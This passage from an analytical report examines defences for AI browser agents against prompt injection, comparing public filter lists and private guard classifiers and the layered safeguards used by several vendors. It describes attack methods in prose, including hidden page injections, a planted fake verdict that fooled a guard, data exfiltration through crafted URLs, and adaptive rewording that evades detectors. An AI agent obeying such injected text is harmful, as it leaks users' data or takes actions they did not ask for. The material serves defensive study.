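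The 1.4% seems to be the success rate per attack, which understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would get through at least once about three-quarters of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some settings are much harder to attack than others and so real attempts are not independent. Anthropic describes a rate of about 1% as a meaningful risk.

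More recently, BrowseSafe++ built an automated attacker that starts with an injection from a live page, tries it on an agent, and revises the wording, format or position each time it fails. A separate program checks whether the agent carried out the injected instructions. Some of the original injections worked on only a few percent of tasks. After revision, the average success rate across the agents was 78.8%, and the highest was 95.4%.

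This is far worse than Anthropic's 1.4%, but the two tests measure different things. BrowseSafe++ counts a case as a successful attack if any of the allowed attempts works, while Anthropic's figure seems to count each attack separately. Anthropic's best result also includes the effect of its classifiers. Both tests show that agents now resist most copied injections, which make up nearly all of those found in surveys of live pages. An attacker who can practise on the same agent and keep revising still has a good chance of success.

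## Who decides what is blocked, and who can object?

The company that trains a guard model also decides what it should block, and the owner of a wrongly blocked website has no rule to look up. Filter lists are far more open. Anyone can read EasyList, dispute a rule with its editors, or copy the list and maintain their own version.

In practice, very few people control the original EasyList, since five contributors made 76.87% of the changes that Snyder and colleagues counted. Many of those changes began as other people's reports, so more people influence the list than the figure suggests. The right to copy the list is a weaker check than it seems, because most people whose blocker uses EasyList by default will probably never look for a rival version.

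### How a blocked site can complain

In April 2018, EasyList's editors added the ads on Read the Docs, a site that hosts software documentation, to their blocklist. According to Read the Docs' *Ads and Ad blockers*, about 32% of the company's ad views disappeared while its traffic stayed the same. The staff first thought they had made a terrible mistake, but the list is public and they found the cause within a couple of days.

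When a site objects, EasyList asks it to identify the rule and explain why the project's policy doesn't cover it. The editors don't accept a site's promises or policies as grounds for removing a rule, since both can change. That seems reasonable when the site makes money from what the list blocks, but the people who wrote a rule also judge complaints about it.

### Paying to get past the blocker

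Read the Docs instead applied to Acceptable Ads, a programme that eyeo started in 2011 to let some ads past its blocker. The programme's standard requires a clear label and, on desktop, limits ads to 15% of the visible page when it first loads. It excludes pop-ups, autoplaying videos and nearly all animation. According to Adblock Plus' *What are Acceptable Ads?*, the blocker shows qualifying ads unless the user turns them off.

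*Update on Ad Blocking and Acceptable Ads* (Fischer, 2018) reports that Read the Docs joined the Acceptable Ads programme on 4 May and that its ad revenue recovered immediately. Read the Docs didn't have to change its ads or pay anything, and more than half of its visitors with ad blockers allowed acceptable ads.

Large advertisers pay a fee to take part in the Acceptable Ads programme, but about 90% of participants pay nothing. Adblock Plus defines a large advertiser as a company that gains more than 10 million extra ad views a month from the programme. A site where 5% of visitors block ads would need about 200 million ad views a month to reach that threshold. The Next Web (2015) put the fee at 30% of the extra revenue. The fee goes to eyeo and, according to AdBlock's *Acceptable Ads FAQ*, pays for developing the blocker as well as running the programme.

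eyeo says that nobody can pay to avoid the criteria. But it earns more when more large advertisers meet them, which gives it a reason to prefer loose criteria. In 2017 it handed them to an independent committee, although it still enforces them. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, object that the industry the committee regulates has also funded it. They add that German courts upheld both ad blocking and the practice of charging for exemptions.

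The developers of uBlock Origin refuse to take part in the Acceptable Ads programme. They argue that ads, "unintrusive" or not, are only the visible part of how websites invade people's privacy. The digital-rights group EFF, which had a similar concern, changed its browser test to check whether a blocker let through a tracker from the Acceptable Ads list, and showed people who failed how to turn the programme off. Adblock Plus also offers a stricter setting that excludes ads with third-party tracking. uBlock Origin doesn't seek donations, so it has no such conflict of interest, but it depends on volunteers.

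A similar programme for agents would be riskier. A shop might pay an agent company to exempt its domain from a detector that keeps raising false alarms. The exemption would also cover any injection a stranger put in a product review there.

### Blocking a whole site because of one author

Volunteers have also made a list for uBlock Origin that blocks sites with AI-written content. In the forum thread *uBlock Origin filter list to block AI generated content and websites*, a user pointed out a proposed rule that would have blocked an entire domain. The complaint concerned one author, who had published both human-written and AI-written articles there.

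Some people in the thread worried about censorship. Another said he would accept some false positives to avoid reading AI text, and one wanted users to choose between a warning and a block. Separate rules for each article would have been fairer to the site, but someone would have had to find every article and keep checking for new ones.

The choice of how much of a site to block is especially serious for a list of hostile pages, because people could exploit a broad rule. If one injected comment were enough to put a whole domain on the list, a shop could post one on a competitor's site and then report it. An entry should therefore cover only the page or section that contains the attack, unless the site's operator is responsible.

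An outsider noticed the overly broad rule while it was still a proposal. That would have been much harder if the list's editors had worked in private.

### What Chrome's Manifest V3 changed

An open list also needs a browser that can use it. In November 2018, Google announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for what Chrome extensions may do. It replaced Manifest V2, under which most ad blockers worked.

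| | Manifest V2 | Manifest V3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking a request | The extension examines each request and decides what to do | The extension gives Chrome its rules in advance, and Chrome applies them |
| Packaged rules | No limit from Chrome | 330,000, shared among all of a user's extensions |
| Updating a list | The extension can download a new list at any time | Packaged rules change with a new version of the extension, but it can add up to 30,000 simple rules in between |
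| Background work | A page that runs continuously | A program that Chrome can suspend |

The limit on added rules, originally 5,000, matters most for updates. Google's *Improvements to content filtering in Manifest V3* cites AdGuard's figure of more than 2,600 changes a week to popular lists. If every change required one added rule, an extension would reach the original limit in less than two weeks and need a new version, while the higher limit of 30,000 would last about 11 weeks. The higher limit applies to rules that simply block or allow a request, which make up 98% to 99% of AdGuard's rules.

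How much updates slow down therefore depends on the blocker. Adblock Plus sends its users the differences between list versions. uBlock Origin Lite, the Manifest V3 replacement for uBlock Origin, was designed so that list corrections wait for the next version of the extension, according to release notes reposted in *uBlock Origin update thread*. That could be a long wait on a site such as reuters.com, which once needed more than one list change a day.

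According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome disabled extensions built on the old system, Manifest V2, for ordinary users in July 2025, and Google removed the last ones from its store on 31 August 2026. CyberInsider points out that the removal also affects people who install extensions from Google's store in other browsers. Microsoft (2026) began moving Edge's users to Manifest V3 in August 2026. Firefox still supports the old method, and Brave applies filter lists without an extension.

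### Google's reasons and the critics' reply

Google's main argument is about security, since an extension that can inspect and change every request can also steal passwords or insert its own ads. Some extensions have done this. Google limits the rules an extension can add later because they bypass the review it gets before entering the store. A rule that redirects requests could, for example, secretly insert affiliate links, which earn a commission on what the user buys. Google also says that limiting the number of rules keeps Chrome from slowing down.

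In *Blog posts on the motivations for webRequest changes*, Meshkov (2019), AdGuard's technology chief, disputed the argument about speed. He wrote that existing blockers ran equally fast with 150,000 or 300,000 rules. He also asked Google to set the same limit for added rules as for packaged ones.

The security argument seems stronger than the speed argument, since most extensions don't need to control every request. But Google sells more advertising than anyone else, so it had a financial interest in what ad blockers could do. Gamba and colleagues argue that this made the redesign a political choice, though Google presented it as a technical one.

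### Did ad blocking get worse?

*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, compared the Manifest V2 and V3 versions of four ad blockers: Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock. Starting in November 2024, the researchers loaded the home pages of 114 ad-supported sites in Chrome with each version and with no blocker, in ten runs. They counted ad spaces with another extension and identified trackers by checking the domains each page contacted against a public database.

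On average, the V3 versions blocked 0.04 fewer ads and 1.62 more trackers per site, but neither difference was statistically significant. The V3 versions more often left a visible gap where an ad had been. In 100 side-by-side comparisons, the gap appeared only with V3 in 14 cases and only with V2 in two.

These results are good evidence that Manifest V3 didn't ruin ad blocking, but they reveal little about slow updates. The study left out sites with anti-adblock measures, where frequent repairs matter most. It also found that early V3 versions of AdGuard and uBlock did as well as later ones. If the early uBlock version still had its original rules, an outdated list made no difference in this test, which would fit Snyder and colleagues' finding that old rules do most of the blocking.

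The study could also have missed a modest decline. Its figures imply a margin of error of about ±0.8 ads per site, which is large relative to the two or three ads the blockers typically removed.

For agents, losing the ability to decide on each request as it is made may matter more than the number of rules. An ordinary Chrome extension has to supply its rules beforehand, so it can no longer hold a request while a learned detector checks it. Extensions can still edit the page, as agent-browser-shield does. But a developer who wants to check each request with a model now has to use another browser or depend on Google.

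### What senders lost when spam filters became private

Gamba and colleagues compare ad blockers with recommendation systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters, three other technologies that were supposed to act on users' behalf. Spam filtering is the closest precedent for guard models, because private classifiers took over most of the filtering that public lists used to do.

In the early years, volunteer groups such as Spamhaus and SpamCop published lists of network addresses that sent spam, and any mail server operator could use the lists. The criteria were fairly transparent, and a listed sender could ask for removal. The lists still caused unfair harm, sometimes by blocking whole ranges of addresses that covered entire regions or internet providers.

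From the mid-2000s, spammers sent messages through large networks of hijacked home computers. Email providers responded with classifiers trained on messages from many customers. Far less spam now reaches inboxes, but senders get no explanation from these systems when a message fails to arrive, and small senders often struggle to get their mail delivered. M3AAWG, the main industry group that sets delivery standards, restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private.

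Gamba and colleagues conclude that individual users gained while senders and other outsiders lost the means to challenge decisions together. They identify three conditions for keeping that ability:

- Outsiders can see enough to judge the decisions, without the company's cooperation.
- They have software or infrastructure that the company doesn't control, so they can act on what they know.
- There is a formal way to challenge decisions.

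Gamba and colleagues accept that classifiers coped better with huge volumes of constantly changing spam. They argue that this advantage can explain one turning point but not the pattern across all four technologies, which differ in whether organised opposition formed and survived. In email, classifiers also needed data that only large providers had, so outsiders could no longer produce a competing judgement.

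They also argue that good results don't require central control, because uBlock Origin on Firefox blocks far more ads than Chrome's built-in filter. This comparison is weak because Chrome's filter isn't designed to block every ad. It removes only the formats that the Coalition for Better Ads, an industry group that Google co-founded, considers unacceptable.

Their argument is more convincing when limited to appeals. Better classification explains why providers stopped relying on public lists, but a provider could use a private classifier and still let a person review a legitimate sender's complaint. However, explaining each decision would also help spammers, so some secrecy may be necessary. Gamba and colleagues say they can't tell from their cases whether inboxes could have improved as much without the loss of organised challenge.

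Injections on public web pages resemble ads in that outsiders can find them, as Khodayari and colleagues did thousands of times, so a public list is feasible. Injections in private emails and on pages behind a login are more like spam, since the agent's provider may be the only one able to collect many examples. Public lists are therefore likely to remain useful for the open web even if private classifiers do better on email.

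### What a wrongly flagged site can find out

Read the Docs noticed its problem because a third of its ad views disappeared, and it could then check a public list. A site flagged by an agent company's private detector has much less evidence. Its server log may show only that an agent loaded a page and left, which also happens when an agent finds a better price elsewhere.

Detectors tend to make the same mistake each time they read the same text, so a security blog that quotes prompt injections might lose nearly every visit from one company's agents, even if the detector's average false positive rate is low. If the company retrains the detector, the problem could appear or disappear without any change to the blog.

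A site's owner could run an agent on a page to check whether the agent blocks it. But a refusal may not show which sentence caused it, and the owner would have to repeat the test with every company's agent. An agent company could help by telling a verified owner which part of the page its detector flagged and by having a person review disputed cases.

An attacker who owns a site could use the same service to improve an injection. This probably adds little risk, because the attacker can already test the page on the agent, and the company could limit how many checks each owner gets. The company also wouldn't have to publish the detector to offer this kind of appeal.

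### Should the rules be secret?

Publishing a rule makes it easier for the people it blocks to object, but also to evade it. According to a copy of EasyList's policy on Ecosyste.ms, some ad companies watch the list's public changes so that they can switch to new domains or scripts. The editors block these companies without warning. EasyList has still remained public for about 20 years, which suggests that publishing rules can work when most of the blocked businesses don't fight every rule.

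PixieBrix, which makes agent-browser-shield, gives example phrases in its rules reference for several kinds of manipulative design, such as "Only 3 left", but says that the injection patterns are "intentionally not reproduced in docs". The reference doesn't include a reason. PixieBrix may want to make evasion harder, or to avoid publishing a page of injection phrases that would set off detectors, including its own.

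If the list of patterns is withheld to keep it secret, that gives little protection, because the same page directs readers to the source code and attackers can test phrases on the extension. The owner of a wrongly blocked site can also test the extension and see which section of the page disappears. Even without the list, this is much more useful for an appeal than a closed detector.

Secrecy helps most with wording rules, which an attacker can evade by rephrasing, and less with channel rules, such as the one that removes HTML comments. It also does little to protect an address list, because an attacker can check whether a domain is listed by trying to visit the site. Publishing address lists and channel rules would therefore give site owners much of the benefit of openness while helping attackers relatively little.

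### Who would fund and check a shared list?

PixieBrix's launch post on hunted.space says that "no single team can keep up alone" with new injection methods. Developers already share some material that could help. *ML PROMPT INJECTION KILLER*, a plan for another defence, proposes to test it on the public data behind BrowseSafe, the detector by Zhang and colleagues. The test set has 3,680 samples covering 11 types of attack. A fixed collection like this is useful for comparing defences, but it can't alert an agent to new attacks. A list of injection signatures, meaning patterns that identify known attacks, would need a steady supply of new reports.

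Agent-browser-shield also includes a copy of JustDeleteMe, a volunteer directory that rates how hard it is to delete an account on various sites. When an agent reaches the sign-up page of a site with a poor rating, the extension adds a warning that lists JustDeleteMe as the source, so a company that disagrees with its rating would know where to complain. A shared list of injections could include its sources in the same way.

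Competing companies can also agree to use one list. Firefox, Safari and Edge adopted a tracker list from the company Disconnect as their default, and Vekaria and colleagues call it the closest thing to a shared industry standard. Agent companies have a similar reason to cooperate, since a known injection on a public page threatens all their users.

They are also the best source of money. Volunteers could maintain the list for free, as they do with EasyList, but they would face attackers with more to gain than most advertisers. According to its post on HN Showcase, PixieBrix plans a paid version for businesses. Revenue from that version could fund PixieBrix's own rules but wouldn't necessarily pay for a public list. Charging the listed sites would be the worst option because it would reward the list's editors for adding more sites or selling exemptions.

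Moderators of decentralised social networks already have experience checking shared blocklists. These networks consist of separate servers, and moderators can use these lists to decide which other servers to cut off. In interviews for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025), several moderators valued comments recording the reason for a block. One suggested a public list of suspects that moderators could comment and vote on, and another wanted scorecards showing how strict each list was.

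The maintainers of a list for agents would also need to keep a copy of each hostile page as the agent saw it. Otherwise, a site could show reviewers a clean version and win its appeal. Each entry should have an expiry date, so that a site doesn't stay blocked for years after its owner removes a malicious comment.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic created for connecting agents to outside tools and data, could host such a list. Gamba and colleagues note that anyone can propose changes to the protocol, but a board of companies that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI controls the foundation's budget and membership rules. User groups have no formal standing, and people harmed by a decision about the protocol have no formal way to contest it. If the foundation ran a list on the same terms, the companies whose agents blocked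 a site would also control the body that heard the site's appeal.

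## How do agent builders combine rules and models, and what does each layer add?

Google, Perplexity, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all protect their browser agents with layers of rules and learned detectors, so that one layer may stop an attack that another missed. The companies differ mainly in how much information each layer receives and how often it interrupts the user.

### Google: a model chooses the sites and Chrome enforces the limit

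Google's Gemini model can carry out tasks in Chrome through a feature called auto browse. Its main model, the planner, reads pages and proposes each action. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the checks around it:

| Layer | Rule or model | What it sees | What happens when it is triggered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Browsing and scam detection | List and model | The address and the page | Chrome warns of a dangerous page |
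| Injection classifier | Model | Every page the agent sees | Chrome prevents actions based on the hostile content |
| User Alignment Critic | Model | A description of the proposed action, but not the page | The planner has to try something else, or hand control to the user |
| Agent Origin Sets | Rule, using sites that a model approved | Where the agent wants to read or act | Chrome withholds the content or refuses the action |
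| Check on addresses the planner writes | Rule | The full address | Chrome refuses any address that isn't known and public |
| Sensitive-site list | Rule | The site, such as a bank | Chrome asks the user first |
| Confirmation of purchases, messages and similar steps | Rules and models | The proposed action | The agent asks permission or leaves the step to the user |

The critic never reads the page, so an attacker can't plant a fake verdict there for it to copy, a trick that worked on WebAgentGuard. But it also has less information, so it may not recognise that a "Close AD" button the planner tries to click is part of an attack. A hijacked planner might also be able to describe a harmful action in harmless terms, depending on how much of the description comes from the browser itself.

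Origin Sets separate the origins an agent may only read from those where it may also click and type. An origin is roughly one host name, such as shop.herald.example. Suppose a user asks the agent to take the ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a supermarket basket. The agent only needs to read the recipe site, but it has to act on the supermarket's. An instruction hidden in the recipe therefore can't make the agent send an email or open the user's bank website, though it could still change what goes into the basket.

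The full design also hides frames from unrelated origins, which would remove many adverts before the planner could read them. Chrome first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent may act, so this benefit came later, if at all. Even the full version depends on a model to decide which sites are relevant, so an attack can get through if the model approves the wrong site, even when Chrome enforces the limit perfectly.

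Companies can set stricter limits. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists policies that let an administrator choose the addresses where auto browse may act. Google still calls the feature experimental in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*.

### Perplexity: a fast detector backed by a slower one

According to Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the deployed agent that supplied the pages for BrowseSafe++ looks for injections with a language-model classifier and 25 fixed text patterns. The patterns match specific wording, so they take little compute to run and are easy to evade.

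In the original BrowseSafe paper, Zhang and colleagues propose that the small detector decide clear cases alone and send doubtful pages to a slower, more capable model. The doubtful pages would also reveal new kinds of attack. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* describes the second model as part of the working system, but the paper only proposes it, so it isn't clear whether Perplexity has deployed it.

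Checking every page with a small detector and sending only the doubtful ones to a large model could save a lot of money. In BrowseSafe++, the small detector cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models. If a large model cost $100 per 1,000 pages and had to check one page in 20, the pair would cost about $5.18 per 1,000. The weakness is that an attacker who gets the small detector to classify a page as safe with high confidence bypasses the large model.

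Zhang and colleagues also suggest passing the small detector's uncertain results to a separate check on the agent's next action, so that this check could be stricter. This seems a good use of weak evidence, since a slightly odd page followed by the agent sending an unexpected email is more suspicious than either alone. They leave measuring the gain to future work.

### Anthropic: classifiers take over most of the approvals

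Anthropic made its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, generally available in 2026. The table combines Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* with its support page, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

| Layer | Rule or model | What it sees | What happens when it is triggered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site blocks | Rule | The site | Claude can't open sites with adult or known pirated content |
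| Financial sites | Probably a rule | The site | Claude asks for permission |
| Administrator's lists | Rule | The site | Claude can use only the sites the organisation allows |
| Content classifiers, called probes | Model | Pages, emails and other results that Claude reads | Claude receives a warning and may check with the user |
| Action classifier | Model | The proposed action, the user's request and sometimes the latest screenshot | The system blocks the action or pauses for approval |
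| Confirmation of risky steps, such as downloads | Not stated | The proposed action | The user approves or refuses |

Anthropic's action classifier does a similar job to Chrome's critic, but it can use a screenshot, which should help it identify what a button does. The screenshot also gives an attacker a way to reach the classifier, because it can contain text from the page.

Some site rules have loosened. The 2025 pilot blocked financial services completely, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, but Claude now asks before opening such a site. The main version of the extension also approves actions automatically by default, unless the classifier flags them. Users can switch back to approving each action themselves.

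Anthropic also prohibits Claude from trading shares, bypassing CAPTCHAs or collecting images of faces, but doesn't say whether fixed code or the model's training enforces these rules. The difference matters because an attacker might persuade a model to ignore its training, which isn't possible with fixed code.

### OpenAI and Microsoft: two kinds of address list

OpenAI uses a list of individual web addresses. A web address can carry data as well as identify a page. If an injection gets an agent to open attacker.example/collect?data= followed by the user's email address, the attacker can read the email address in the server's log. The user may not notice, because just loading an image can send the data.

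OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites doesn't fully stop attackers from stealing a user's data through links. Many legitimate sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can send the data through a trusted domain. OpenAI instead keeps an index of public addresses, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. If an address exactly matches one in the index, the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to find another source or the user has to approve the link.

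A rule allowing addresses that were public before the conversation doesn't require anyone to judge whether a site is honest, because such an address is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. The rule doesn't check the page's content, so a public page with an injection would pass. In principle, an attacker could also publish one page for each letter of the alphabet and have the agent spell out a secret by visiting the pages in the order of its letters, unless another check detected the pattern.

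OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) extends the method, called Safe Url, to pages that the agent opens in OpenAI's Atlas browser. When an address would send information from the conversation to a third party, the system either blocks it or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. According to OpenAI's help page, if a website's owner asks OpenAI not to catalogue its pages, ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link there, so owners can trigger extra questions without meaning to.

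Microsoft relies more on lists of whole sites. *Considerations for Safe Agentic Browsing* (2025) describes the October 2025 preview of Microsoft's Edge agent. By default, the agent could open only a curated set of sites, and the user had to approve any others. A stricter setting required approval for every site. The agent could not get past a block from SmartScreen, Microsoft's list of dangerous sites, unlike the certificate warning that Browser Use clicked through. Microsoft could also add a site to a separate blocklist for its agent within hours.

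Models then checked the content for injections and the agent's behaviour for signs that it had drifted from its task. A further layer of fixed limits stopped the agent from downloading files, opening other programs, using saved passwords or granting a site permission to use the camera.

Microsoft's later support page, *Browse with Copilot*, still describes blocklists for high-risk sites such as gambling, along with settings for individual sites. For businesses, Microsoft's *Edge for Business presents the world's first secure enterprise AI browser* (2025) describes an agent limited to approved sites and recommends starting with a short list. An approved list is practical for an employee who uses the same ten tools every day, but much less practical for someone comparing hotels.

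### How much protection do two layers give?

Suppose 1,000 attacks reach an agent. Rules stop 500 of them and a model catches 90% of the rest, so 50 (5%) succeed. If the attacker learns how to fool the model, and the model then catches only 10% of what the rules let through, 450 (45%) succeed.

The rules are just as useful in the second case, and they keep the overall attack success rate below 50% however badly the model does. This holds only if the attacker can't also adapt to the rules. If the attacker could rewrite all 500 blocked attacks in a form the rules allow, 900 of the 1,000 would succeed.

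Anthropic's results suggest that a drop of this size can happen. In the November 2025 test described earlier, Anthropic's improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, a reduction of 83%. In a newer Anthropic test with stronger attacks from professional testers, the best safeguards from November 2025 cut the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%, a reduction of 5%. Anthropic also changed how it graded attacks between the tests, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference.

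The calculation also applies the model's 90% catch rate to attacks that have already passed the rules, but developers usually measure a detector on all attacks. Suppose the model catches 900 of the original 1,000. The share that gets past both layers could be anywhere from zero, if the rules stop all 100 attacks the model misses, to 10%, if they stop none of them. The 5% figure is correct only if the two layers fail independently, meaning that the model does equally well on attacks the rules catch and attacks they miss.

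Real layers probably overlap more than that, since detectors and rules both do best on hidden text. Models also tend to fail on the same cases. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked seven agents on the same 1,024 tasks in BrowseSafe++, revising the injections separately for each agent. All seven agents failed on 27.7% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 12% expected if they had failed independently. These were agents, not layers of one defence, but two detectors that read the same page would probably share weaknesses in the same way.

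One layer can weaken another. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a filter that removes safety instructions a later check depends on. Something similar may have happened in the test by Khodayari and colleagues, where models followed more injections after text extraction removed the signs that a sentence was hidden.

### How false alarms add up

Each layer that can block a page on its own adds false alarms. If one layer wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages, an agent that reads 20 pages has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. With three such layers, the chance rises to about 45% if their mistakes are independent. It is lower if the layers tend to flag the same harmless pages, because the user is then interrupted once instead of three times.

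A builder can reduce false alarms by requiring two layers to agree before flagging a page, but an attacker then has to fool only one of them. Perplexity's proposed design is a compromise, since the larger model can clear a doubtful page but doesn't review pages that the small detector clearly flags or passes.

### What happens when a layer is removed?

None of these companies' documents reports a test that removes each layer in turn. Such a test would show, for example, whether Chrome's critic still stops many attacks once the site limits are in place. Without it, outsiders can't tell which layers stop the most attacks.

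Anthropic's newer test comes closest. Attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without safeguards, and none succeeded with both the probes and the action classifier. With both layers, the rate was also zero for Sonnet 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5, where the successful attacks were all in scenarios Anthropic calls low-severity. These are very good results, but they don't isolate the effect of the site rules or the confirmations. Anthropic also doesn't mention letting the testers revise their attacks against the new combination, and older safeguards have failed when attackers could do this.

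BrowseSafe++ contains the most detailed public test of a single layer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, first without and then with protection from their small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page and carried on.

| | Agent alone | Agent with detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success of the original injections | 4.0% | 1.4% |
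| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Success within 64 attempts, for attacks that had to change something, such as a file | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, so it was very effective against copied attacks. It mostly just slowed an attacker who could keep trying. The average number of attempts rose from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failure as 64 attempts, but the attacker still succeeded on most tasks. The increase could be valuable on a real service, where 17 attempts are easier to notice than 10.

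The detector also wrongly flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the share of completed tasks fell by 6.6 percentage points. Almost every false alarm therefore seems to have made a task fail, probably because the agent needed the page. In 14 cases, the attack succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page. Some of these attacks were meant only to disrupt the task, and blocking the page also disrupted it.

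This test is harsher than most real attacks because the attacker got detailed feedback after each failure. The agent also used a small model. Claude Sonnet 5, with no detector, failed on 30.7% of the tasks.

### Which layers make up for each other's gaps?

Layers complement each other when they use different information. A detector that reads only the screenshot can't determine where the button on an AdaptiveVPI pop-up leads, but the browser has the address before opening it. A blocklist would probably miss a new domain, so it would be better to check whether the address is public or relevant to the task, as OpenAI and Google do.

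An address check won't catch an injected comment on GitHub or another trusted site, because the address is public, relevant and safe for most purposes. A detector that reads the comment might stop it.

Some attacks get past both rule lists and learned models. OpenAI describes an email about a company restructuring that told an assistant to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI argues that classifiers usually miss such well-developed attacks because detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A limit on the agent's actions can work without detecting the lie, by stopping the agent from sending private details to an unfamiliar address.

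Microsoft's limits would also have helped against AdaptiveVPI. An agent that can't download files or change permissions is protected from two of the benchmark's three harmful outcomes, even if the pop-up fools it. The third outcome is typing details into a fake sign-in form. The ban on saved passwords would help there only if the agent hadn't got the password from somewhere else.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that builders should treat the model itself as untrusted and enforce the important limits outside it. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) similarly argues that detection makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule out any class of attack. These arguments are convincing for actions such as payments, where even a small failure rate is too high.

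An action limit helps less when the attacker only wants the agent to give a wrong answer. In BrowseSafe++, adaptive attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.6% of the time when the goal was to change its answer, but 7.9% of the time when the goal was to change something outside the conversation. An action limit can't stop an agent from repeating a false price, because the agent must be able to answer the user. Against these attacks, the agent depends on its own judgement and the page detector.

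*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also reports that agents with fixed limits complete fewer tasks than agents protected by detectors. It attributes part of the gap to planning models that aren't told which limits apply, and so produce plans that the system refuses. Giving the planner the limits in advance should therefore let agents complete some of these tasks. Chrome does something similar when the critic sends the planner the reason for a rejection.

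### Delay, cost and too many questions

Checking an address against a list takes much less time than running a language model. BrowseSafe-Guard took between 81 and 213 milliseconds per page, depending on the format. A page detector can run while the agent plans its next step. An action checker is more likely to slow the agent down, because it can't start until the agent has chosen an action. On a task with 30 actions, it may add 30 model calls.

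The price of page detection depends mostly on the size of the model. At the BrowseSafe++ prices, checking 30 pages would cost about half a cent with the small detector and between $0.57 and $5.42 with a frontier model, and few people would pay $5 to protect a search for an inexpensive product.

Confirmations take up the user's attention instead. If an agent does one nine-step task a day and asks about every step, its user will see about 270 questions a month, nearly all of them about harmless actions. OpenAI cautions that frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking. Chrome asks before a purchase or a message, which should produce far fewer questions, and Anthropic's automatic approvals should produce fewer still. But with automatic approval, the user sees a dangerous action only if the classifier flags it, so confirmation is no longer a layer independent of the classifier.

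The content of a confirmation question also matters. In an example from Microsoft's preview, the user saw a warning that Wikipedia might not be related to the task and had to choose whether to continue. Most people would continue, since Wikipedia is familiar and the warning doesn't mention what the agent will do there. OpenAI's version shows the information that would leave the conversation, which gives the user something specific to judge. A request to approve a payment should likewise name the shop and the amount. Even then, a confirmation is weak protection against a fake shop, because the user did ask to buy something.

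Anthropic and Microsoft also advise people to watch for unusual behaviour while the agent works, but this is unlikely to catch a careful attack. In the BrowseSafe-Guard test, the agent still finished the user's own task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, so the user would have got the expected result.
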